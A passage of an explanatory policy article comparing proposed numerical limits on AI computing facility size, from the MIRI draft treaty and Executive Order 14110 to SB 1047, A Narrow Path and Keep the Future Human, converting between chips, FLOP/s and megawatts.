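# Published proposals for numerical limits on the size of AI computing facilities

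## What a limit on facility size counts

A limit on the size of AI computing facilities imposes a duty or a ban on any data centre whose computing hardware exceeds a stated quantity. Developers train large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, on thousands of specialised chips, which they install close together because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Treaty drafts, bills and policy papers have named sizes above which an operator would have to register the site, would need a licence for it, or could not build it. These sizes range from 16 chips to about 100,000. Some proposals state them in chips, some in operations per second and some in megawatts, so the numbers have to be converted before they can be compared.

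Most people who propose such limits worry about what AI models can do, and use hardware as a stand-in for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt to progress toward AI far more capable than humans. They write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training, so they use computing resources as a proxy. This proxy is fairly practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

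### Total computation and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The speed of a chip or a site is measured in floating-point operations per second, written FLOP/s. People often confuse the two abbreviations.

Picture a tank under a tap. Training compute is the water in the tank, in litres, and speed is the flow, in litres per minute. A narrow tap will fill the same tank as a wide one if somebody leaves it open for long enough. For a training run the relation is:

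training compute = speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that a real run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips wait part of the time for data from memory or from each other, and because hardware fails. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate what training runs cost, and the examples here use the same figure.

A site with a speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, running at 50% utilisation, performs about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 23 days and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes nearly eight months. Halving the size of the site would double both times. A limit on facility size therefore makes training runs take longer but does not rule out any amount of training compute.

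Scher and colleagues rely on this. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and separately requires monitoring of any cluster of chips faster than 16 NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip. They argue that an illegally large run on smaller, unmonitored hardware would be "infeasibly slow". Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At full utilisation, they would take a little over seven days to perform 10^22 FLOP, which agrees with the draft's figure of around one week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years, or four at 50% utilisation. A company with competitors could not wait that long, but a patient government might, and linking several small clusters together could shorten the run. Scher and colleagues say they set the monitoring threshold low partly to make such linking difficult.

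A size limit is also broader than its purpose, because a large site may not be training any models. Operators use the same chips to run finished models for customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that a facility can run many workloads in parallel or be split among several users. A site's speed is a measure of the fastest training run it could support, not of the runs its users carry out.

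*Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU AI Act, describes two ways to estimate the compute used in a training run. The hardware-based estimate is essentially the formula above, while the parameter-based estimate starts from the size of the model. A regulator can use the parameter-based estimate to check a developer's declaration, but not to decide how large a building may be, because the model does not exist yet.

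### Chips, operations per second and megawatts

Counting chips is the simplest method but also the crudest, because chips differ greatly in speed and newer ones are generally faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page on a site in Memphis, Tennessee, provides an example. The company's stock-market filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 processors. Epoch AI estimates that these are as fast as 278,000 H100s, or roughly 2.5 H100s per processor. The cluster would be about 10% over a cap of 100,000 chips of any model, but nearly three times the size allowed by a cap of 100,000 H100s.

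Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and a rack sold as the GB200 NVL72 holds 36 superchips, or 72 processors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that people in the industry who refer to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. If a limit doesn't define the term, a count could be off by a factor of two even when no one is trying to cheat.

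The usual fix is to count in H100-equivalents, a unit of speed equal to one H100 chip. Scher and colleagues define it as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The unit ignores other properties that matter in training, notably how much fast memory a chip has. They concede this but judge that memory matters less than speed, which seems right for a rule that has to be simple enough for a treaty.

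The number of operations a chip performs per second depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise, but the chip can process more of them each second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so switching from 16 bits to 8 doubles a site's stated speed with no change to the hardware. NVIDIA's data sheets normally double the figure again by assuming "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI removes this second doubling because it does not apply to most uses.

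A ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s that doesn't specify precision could mean about 10,000 H100s (16-bit), 5,000 (8-bit) or 2,500 (8-bit with sparsity). The 8-bit reading is reasonable because, to Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

The MIRI draft addresses this gap by also defining its unit in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100's TPP is nearly the same at 16 bits (990 × 16 = 15,840) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The draft counts a training run's total FLOP as either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so training in 8-bit numbers does not lower the total.

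H100-equivalents mostly avoid this problem too. Epoch AI calculates them from 8-bit speeds and MIRI from 16-bit speeds, but the two methods give the same count for any chip that, like the H100, doubles its speed when the bit length halves.

One advantage of a limit in megawatts is that outsiders can estimate a site's power. Epoch AI does so from permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. But sites differ in how much computation they get from each megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of power and computing capacity equal to 818,000 H100s. It estimates 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas. New Carlisle is therefore about a quarter larger under a megawatt rule, while a rule in FLOP/s would make Abilene the larger site by about the same proportion. A fixed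 megawatt limit also permits more computing as chips improve.

Whether a facility exceeds a limit in megawatts also depends on which measure of power the law uses. IT power is the capacity that the computing equipment needs. Total facility power adds cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI estimates by default by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for everyone else. Both measures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. A site with 18 MW of IT power would therefore be under a 20 MW limit on IT power but over a 20 MW limit on total facility power, which would be roughly 22 to 25 MW. If the limit applied to the average draw of the computing equipment, the site would count as 11 to 14 MW.

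A limit on facility size needs a rule for where a site ends, whatever unit it uses. Epoch AI's definition, which suits a survey, treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. Two halls 50 km apart with a fast link would therefore be two sites under Epoch AI's definition but one cluster under MIRI's. A definition based only on the site boundary would encourage operators to split a large facility into several small ones.

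### A common scale

One conversion is enough to put the published numbers side by side:

10,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision ≈ 10 MW of IT power

The speed figure is nearly exact, since 10,000 × 990 trillion is 9.9 × 10^18. The power figure is rougher. It assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent, including the chip's share of its server, but leaves out cooling, which would bring the total to 12–14 MW at Epoch AI's default ratios. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an Existential Risk Observatory paper on how inspectors might find hidden data centres, uses the same 10 MW figure.

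Power at real sites is around 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 MW for 276,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW each, at an older Memphis site that still has H100s among its chips. Among the five largest sites by computing capacity, the ratio runs from 0.8 kW at Abilene to 1.3 kW at New Carlisle. Using 1 kW for every site therefore introduces an error of up to 30%, which matters very little when comparing proposals that differ by factors of ten or a thousand, though it would matter a lot in a court case.

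| H100-equivalents | Speed at 16-bit | Speed at 8-bit | IT power | Time for a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 kW | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1 MW | 7.6 months |
| 10,000 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 10 MW | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 100 MW | 2.3 days |

The last column assumes 16-bit training at 50% utilisation. With 8-bit training at the same utilisation, every time in it would halve.

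### Reporting thresholds, licensing thresholds and ceilings

The effect of a size limit depends on what happens above it. Above a reporting threshold, the operator must declare or register the site but can make it as large as it likes. Above a licensing threshold, the operator needs permission, which an authority can refuse or grant with conditions. A ceiling prohibits larger sites altogether. Setting a reporting threshold ten times too low creates unnecessary paperwork, but the same error in a ceiling shuts down data centres that gave no reason for concern.

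The label on a threshold can be misleading. In the MIRI draft, the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents triggers declaration and monitoring, but larger clusters remain legal in declared facilities. The draft's prohibition applies to training runs, at 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP fall above what the draft calls the "Monitored Threshold", but inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve them in writing before they start, so this is in substance a licensing threshold.

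Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds of several proposals and sort them into two groups, "strict" for prohibitions and "regulated" for everything that triggers licensing or monitoring. This is good enough for studying what inspectors can detect. But the "regulated" group combines proposals that let an authority refuse permission with those that don't, and that is the most important distinction for judging how severe a proposal is.

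### The largest site in operation

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's overview of 99 sites lists it at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or nearly 150 times the 10,000-chip site on the common scale. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to IT power at the sites it covers, so the whole facility would need between 1,500 and 1,900 MW. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor, so its full capacity may not be available to any single training run.

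These are estimates, and the order of the largest sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's ranking, as updated on 6 November 2026, put New Carlisle first by power at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, although Colossus 2 already ranked first by computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2. It also estimates that its database covers only 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a larger site could be missing, though big sites are the hardest to overlook.

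*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months. More recently, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* lists a doubling time of ten months for power. In September 2024 the largest site, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cap at that size would have held the record there, and today it would limit a site to about 7% of the size of Colossus 2.

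## The United States reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to federal agencies on AI. The order set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s on the common scale. This is at the top of the range of published numbers, and a duty to report is among the mildest of the proposed rules.

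The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order used that term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. Biden left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters counted and to update the definitions regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the default thresholds were 10^26 operations of training compute for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

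### The test for a cluster

The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". A company with 150,000 H100s split equally among halls in five states would therefore have had no cluster to report. Section 4.2 of the order, which contains the test, does not define a datacenter, so two neighbouring buildings on one campus could have counted as one datacenter or two.

The machines also had to be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C are in the same cluster even without a direct link. Without that word, an owner could have argued that a hall full of chips was not a single cluster because each chip links directly to only a handful of others. The speed condition separates training clusters from halls of servers that work independently. But 100 Gbit/s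 is a standard speed for network equipment, and a network running at exactly that speed does not meet the condition because the text says "over".

The third condition was a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second". Because the figure is theoretical, an owner adds up the rated speeds of all its chips, however much they are used. The condition includes integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so an owner cannot claim an exemption because its chips don't do floating-point arithmetic. Read literally, a capacity "of" 10^20 means exactly 10^20, but presumably everyone read it as a minimum.

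Finally, the capacity had to be "for training AI". These words describe what the hardware can do, so the natural reading is that a site running finished models for customers also counted if its machines could have trained one. A narrower reading, limited to sites actually used for training, would have been hard to apply because operators can switch a cluster between training models and running them.

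### Which sites were above it

The order did not specify precision or sparsity, so 10^20 operations per second could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, 50,500 at 8-bit, or 25,300 at 8-bit with sparsity.

In October 2023, probably no site in the world reached the threshold, at least at 16 bits. The largest site of September 2024, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. At that rate, the largest site in October 2023 would have had about 43,000, which is slightly below the threshold at 8 bits and well above it if sparsity counts. This extrapolation is rough because the size of the largest site grows in jumps. My best estimate is that no sites exceeded the threshold at 16 bits, zero or one did at 8 bits, and a few did with sparsity.

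In September 2024, Commerce Department officials estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Colossus 1, the largest AI site in the world, shows why the range could start at zero. Its capacity was almost exactly at the threshold when measured at 16-bit precision and about twice the threshold at 8-bit precision, so whether it was reportable depended on the precision used, which the order did not specify.

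Numerical precision hardly matters for the biggest sites today. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 is at nearly 15 times the 16-bit threshold, Abilene at ten times, New Carlisle at eight times and Colossus 1, after its expansion, at 2.7 times. A site shared by several companies could count as several clusters if their networks are separate, but these four sites are large enough that at least one cluster at each would probably qualify. More sites must qualify, because New Carlisle is far above the threshold despite being only among the five largest, and Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. A fair guess is a few dozen sites worldwide.

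### Training a reportable model

The formula for training compute relates the order's two thresholds. A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At 50% utilisation it would take 23 days, and in three months it could perform about 3.9 × 10^26 operations, about four times the threshold for a model. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about 38 hours if a single developer had all of it.

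Much smaller sites could also train a reportable model. At 16 bits and 50% utilisation, 6,400 H100s, about 6% of the cluster threshold, would reach 10^26 operations in a year. About 26,000 would do so in three months, a more realistic length for a commercial run. The cluster threshold therefore did not cover every site that could train a 10^26 model. This gap was tolerable in the case of domestic developers, because they had to report such a model whatever hardware they used.

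The 10^20 threshold mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on rented machines. By default, a model met the definition only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer who rented a cluster of 50,000 H100s and trained for about 47 days instead of 23 would have stayed outside the definition, at least on the 16-bit reading. The customers such a rule is meant to find are the most likely to accept a three-week delay to avoid being reported.

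The order had a lower model threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A hundred H100s could perform that many operations in about 23 days, and a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could do so in roughly half an hour. The government would therefore have learned almost nothing from the cluster reports about who was able to train such a model.

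### Why 10^20

Neither Section 4.2 of the order nor Commerce's 2024 proposal explains the figure, although the proposal explains over several pages why the government wanted the information. Any account of why this number was chosen has to be an inference.

The drafters may have derived the figure from the threshold for models. If they had already settled on 10^26 operations for models, they could naturally have called a cluster large if it performed that many in a couple of weeks, and 10^20 operations per second is the nearest power of ten. At 50% utilisation, the same run would take about eight months at 10^19 and a little over two days at 10^21. The drafters may also have wanted to begin just above the frontier, so that the duty would apply to the next generation of sites and to hardly anybody on the day of signing. Commerce officials remarked in 2024 that the threshold for models still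 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the numbers.

Neither of them involves a danger that begins at 10^20 operations per second. That matters little for a reporting threshold, which Commerce could move, but it would be a serious weakness in a ceiling. The order gives no reason to think that sites become dangerous at 100,000 H100s.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

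The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls, began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The survey did not cover companies that only owned a large cluster. In September BIS proposed a permanent rule and allowed a month for comments.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about the industries that national defence depends on. This shaped BIS's stated purpose. It wanted to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, partly to judge whether the government should stimulate development. It also wanted to learn about unreliable models, theft and misuse.

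BIS kept the figure of 10^20 but dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single datacenter. Two halls of 60,000 H100s each, in different towns, would have been two clusters under the order, both below the threshold at 16 bits, but one reportable cluster under the proposal if a fast enough network joined them. BIS also narrowed the requirement by raising the networking speed from over 100 to over 300 Gbit/s, so a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links would no longer have been reportable, however many chips it had. BIS gave no reason in the proposal for either change.

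BIS clarified that capacity meant speed "without sparsity", which ruled out the reading under which 25,300 H100s would reach the threshold. It also clarified that a multiply-accumulate, the step A × B + C that makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, counts as two operations. The industry normally counts it this way, but an owner who counted it as one would have halved the rated speed of its site. BIS still did not specify precision, so the threshold could still mean either 101,000 or 50,500 H100s.

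Companies would have notified BIS by email every quarter of any qualifying cluster or training run, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to provide any clarification. A company that had filed a notification but had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters.

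The proposal includes surprisingly little about clusters beyond the initial notification to BIS. The listed topics for follow-up questions are training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), safety test results, and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could have asked about anything else, and the order still required companies to report a cluster's location and computing power. But a cloud company that owned 100,000 chips and trained no models would have received questions designed mainly for companies that train models.

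### What commenters objected to

The trade associations mostly objected to the paperwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for them once a year. BIS had estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. All three associations called this too low, and the Chamber listed the staff who would have to contribute, from data centre managers to lawyers, but none of them offered its own estimate. Even if the true figure were five times higher, it would be less than the work of one full-time employee at a company with tens of thousands of the most expensive chips on the market. SIIA also raised a concern about start-ups, but this applies more to model developers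 who rent their hardware than to owners of clusters this large.

Their complaint about repeat reports was better founded. The Chamber asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and the other two associations raised the same problem. In its introduction to the rule, BIS promised that a company with no changes could send a simple notice. But the regulation itself provided a short form only for companies with no qualifying activities, and did not specify whether continuing to own a cluster counted as an activity.

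The associations also wanted a guarantee that the public could not obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. CCIA and SIIA objected to submission by email. SIIA warned that anyone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and its password. This concern seems right, because a list of the country's largest AI sites, with locations and building plans, would be valuable to a spy or saboteur.

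None of the three proposed an alternative to 10^20. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS for a consistent way of counting computation, and both recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Those principles deal with training compute, so they would not by themselves have settled how to rate a site's speed.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) raised a more basic objection. The think tank argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because some models trained with a lot of it are harmless and some trained with less are dangerous. It preferred thresholds based on how well a model performs. That is a reasonable argument against the 10^26 threshold, at least for finished models, but it doesn't apply to clusters, because there is no model to test for dangerous capabilities until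 someone trains one.

In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended adding a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could also report. This would have given BIS a way to learn of clusters whose owners did not report them.

### California's version

While BIS was working on its rule, California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It used the federal definition of a cluster with small corrections. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, specifies a capacity of "at least" 10^20 operations per second and covers machines that "can be used for" training AI, which settles two of the ambiguities in the order. The bill kept the speed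 of 100 Gbit/s but did not require the machines to be in a single datacenter. Like the order, it did not specify precision. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an earlier version, contains the same definition.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One datacenter | No condition | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
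| Capacity, operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20, without sparsity | At least 10^20 |
| Main duty on the operator | Report existence, location and computing power | Notify every quarter, then answer questions | Check customers and be able to shut down their models |

California would have required an operator to have written procedures for any customer who used enough computing power to train a "covered model", initially one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. Unlike the federal rules,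 California's would not have required the operator to report that its cluster existed.

An operator faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation, a very small sum for a company with a cluster of this size, and up to $100,000 for a later one. Fines for related violations were capped at $10 million.

As with the federal cloud provision, a customer willing to train more slowly could have avoided all of these checks by training a covered model with an operator whose clusters were all below 10^20. The gap could have changed, because a state agency would have revised the model threshold every year from 2027, while the bill had no such procedure for the cluster threshold. If the agency had raised the model threshold to 10^27, a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would have needed 230 days to reach it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and CalMatters'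 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists it as failed.

### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. BIS had not finalised its rule by then. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) also told two of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later administration could demand the same reports without a new law.

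Six months later, Trump allowed data centres that need more than 100 MW of new electrical load to qualify for loans, grants and tax incentives, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). On the common scale, 100 MW of IT power is again about 100,000 H100s. The match is probably a coincidence of round numbers, but it means that the federal government offered to subsidise sites of about the size that Biden wanted owners to report.

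## Licensing tiers and ceilings in A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human

Executive Order 14110 let companies build clusters of any speed as long as they reported those above a threshold. Two plans for preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, set ceilings at speeds similar to that threshold. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) comes from ControlAI, a campaign group. *Keep the Future Human* is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He first argued for hard limits on computation in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), which he rewrote as *Keep the Future Human* in 2025 with much higher numbers. The new version proposes its limits in *How to not build AGI* and defines them in *Appendixes*.

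According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* requires licensing from 10^17 FLOP/s and sets a ceiling at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 100 and 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. They give thresholds ten times higher for *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's 2025 essay, at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 and 100,000 H100s. Both plans also regulate training from 10^25 FLOP and make it illegal above 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's ceiling, however, limits how fast one AI system may run and does not limit the size of the site.

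### The ceiling in A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could cause human extinction and considers what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years. The response also has to be stable and coordinated between countries, because a rule that one country imposed on the rest would create new dangers.

Under A Narrow Path, national regulators independent of political decision-making would run the licensing system. They could shut down a training run or an entire project and permanently revoke a licence. Before releasing a system, a developer would need a valid safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own because it channels all frontier development through a single international body.

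Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals, describe what a licence would involve under the ControlAI plan. An authority approves training runs in advance, companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are, and a register records where chips are. The plan also includes an "Application License" for changes that make an existing model more capable. This licence has no FLOP threshold, which is sensible because a developer can sometimes add a dangerous ability to a finished model with very little computation.

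The survey lists 10^17 and 10^19 as processing speeds without specifying what they apply to. They seem to apply to individual sites, because the plan's other measures include on-site inspectors, satellite and aerial surveillance, and monitoring of power consumption, which are all ways to find and check buildings. A ceiling per developer would be much stricter, because a company with five sites would have to divide 10,000 H100s among them. The calculations below assume a ceiling per site.

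Even on that reading, the limit is severe. When A Narrow Path came out in 2024, the largest AI site was already about ten times the ceiling, and Colossus 2 is now nearly 150 times the ceiling. The largest operators would have had to break up their sites from the first day, not just stop expanding them.

The ControlAI plan's cap on training compute, 10^27 FLOP, was far more lenient than its site ceiling, which was well below the frontier. According to Aguirre, no one had used that much compute to train a system when he published his 2025 version.

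The licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is low too. It equals about a hundred H100s, which fit in 13 standard eight-chip servers. Many universities and start-ups own that much hardware, and most of them do nothing like frontier development. A licence for a site this small would have to be cheap and quick to obtain, or regulators would spend most of their time on operators who pose no danger.

### What Keep the Future Human limits

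Aguirre's ceiling is a "hard limit on the compute rate of AI model outputs", starting at 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments would impose it on AI systems hosted in their territory. The definition of the rate, in Keep the Future Human, begins with everything that went into a single output, such as an answer or an action. This includes the computation that produced the answer, the training of the model, the preparation of its data, and the work of any other model whose output it used. The total is the "Output Compute". The "Inference Compute Rate" is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. (Inference means running a finished model.)

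For example, a system that spends 10^18 FLOP on each output and produces one every ten seconds runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the limit. If it produced a hundred outputs every second, it would reach the limit.

Under this definition a data centre can be any size. Colossus 2 could host 14 systems that each ran at the maximum rate. The limit also does not clearly slow down training, since a model in training is not yet producing outputs for anyone. Reinforcement learning is a less clear case, because the model learns from outputs that it generates during training. But a developer with all of Colossus 2 could legally train up to the 10^27 FLOP cap in about 20 days at 40% utilisation.

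As a shortcut, the appendix also approximates the rate of a steadily running model as the speed of the whole cluster. This works if the cluster is busy with a single problem, but it fails for a chatbot with a million users, whose conversations cannot affect each other. Each conversation is a separate series of outputs with a very low rate under the definition, but the shortcut assigns the chatbot the speed of the entire cluster, which could put it over the legal limit just because many people use it. The definition is clearly the better rule here, and an agency that adopted the limit would have to drop the shortcut for shared clusters.

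The definition handles groups of cooperating AI agents well. If a thousand agents exchange messages, each one's output depends on the others' earlier work, so their computation counts towards a single rate. An operator could not evade the limit by splitting a fast system into many slow ones that communicate. Aguirre's earlier version was weaker on this point because it limited the speed of "a given neural network", although he warned in the same text that enough networks, correctly connected, might together be superhuman.

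The cap of 10^27 FLOP also applies to outputs. An autonomous system builds on its own earlier work, so the computation behind its latest output keeps growing. At the rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, it would reach the total in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, and sooner if its training had already used a good part of the allowance. Computation from before a human made "a significant change to the input" is not counted. Although the essay does not say so, the two caps together therefore limit how long a very fast system may work without human involvement, which is probably closer to what worries Aguirre than either number alone. The word "significant" weakens this limit, because an operator could pay someone to rewrite a paragraph of instructions every three months.

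### How the numbers changed

The earlier essay expressed its limits as variables, N yottaFLOP (10^24 FLOP) for training and M petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) for running a model. Aguirre argued there for stopping at roughly the existing level, and his examples set both N and M at ten. The resulting training cap was 10^25 FLOP, and the speed cap was 10^16 FLOP/s, about the speed of ten H100s or thirty high-end gaming cards. By 2025 the proposed training cap was a hundred times higher and the speed cap ten thousand times higher.

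The reason for the training cap also changed. The earlier text argued for freezing AI at the frontier, and its cap of 10^25 FLOP was roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Aguirre admitted that he didn't know how far AI could advance before humans lost control of it, and thought the point of no return might come with the next generation or the one after. He wanted to stop at once because the race between developers would only get harder to interrupt, and because companies rarely give up a system after paying to build it.

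Keep the Future Human supports the 2025 figure with a single sentence in a note, which says that the figure exceeds the training compute of any existing system and that a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified. The chapter repeats the earlier warning that it is dangerous to develop systems first and judge their safety afterwards, but a cap above the frontier lets developers do that for a while. The chapter does not give a separate reason for 10^20 FLOP/s or explain why either figure went up.

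The cap probably rose because the frontier had moved. A cap of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would have outlawed models that companies were already selling, and it is much harder to ask a government for that than for a ban on models nobody has built. The change is politically understandable, but it weakens the case for 10^27 as a safety limit. If the cap rose a hundredfold between two versions of an essay to keep up with the frontier, it is hard to see why it should not rise again.

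The earlier version let an international agency raise the limits if that was safe. The 2025 version, more cautiously, also lets the agency lower them to compensate for better algorithms.

Neither version fully settles which numerical precision to use when counting operations. The earlier one proposes counting 16-bit operations until conversion factors are worked out. The later one leaves the choice to a standards body such as NIST, the American agency for measurement standards, and its own examples are inconsistent. It equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which would make a B200 ten times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 imply a ratio of about 2.5. The H100 figure assumes 16-bit numbers, but the B200 figure is correct only if the chips use 4-bit numbers, at which they are four times as fast as at 16 bits. At 16-bit precision,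 10^18 FLOP/s would require about 400 B200s.

### Reports, permissions and licences

The lower speed, 10^18 FLOP/s, has two functions in Aguirre's plan. In the main chapter it is a reporting threshold. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or runs one faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, would have to tell a regulator how much computation the model uses. The reports would start as quarterly good-faith estimates. Eventually each output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the computation behind it.

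The appendix applies the same number to hardware, where it works like a licensing threshold. Chip makers would have to build controls into any chips in a fast-linked cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s or more. To keep running, these chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on how the cluster was being used. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, which would also report the total to a government agency. Keep the Future Human suggests that several governors could share this control, so that a chip would need signed messages from, say, three of five. If each permission covers a short enough period, a governor can switch off a model by not renewing it.

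Aguirre's licences for models depend mostly on what a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten's classification of his lower thresholds as a licensing regime is therefore misleading for models, though it is right for clusters. Keep the Future Human sorts models by three properties. A model is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks in the real world without much supervision, strong in generality if it can do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at its best tasks.

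| Tier | Models | Condition for training | Condition for release |
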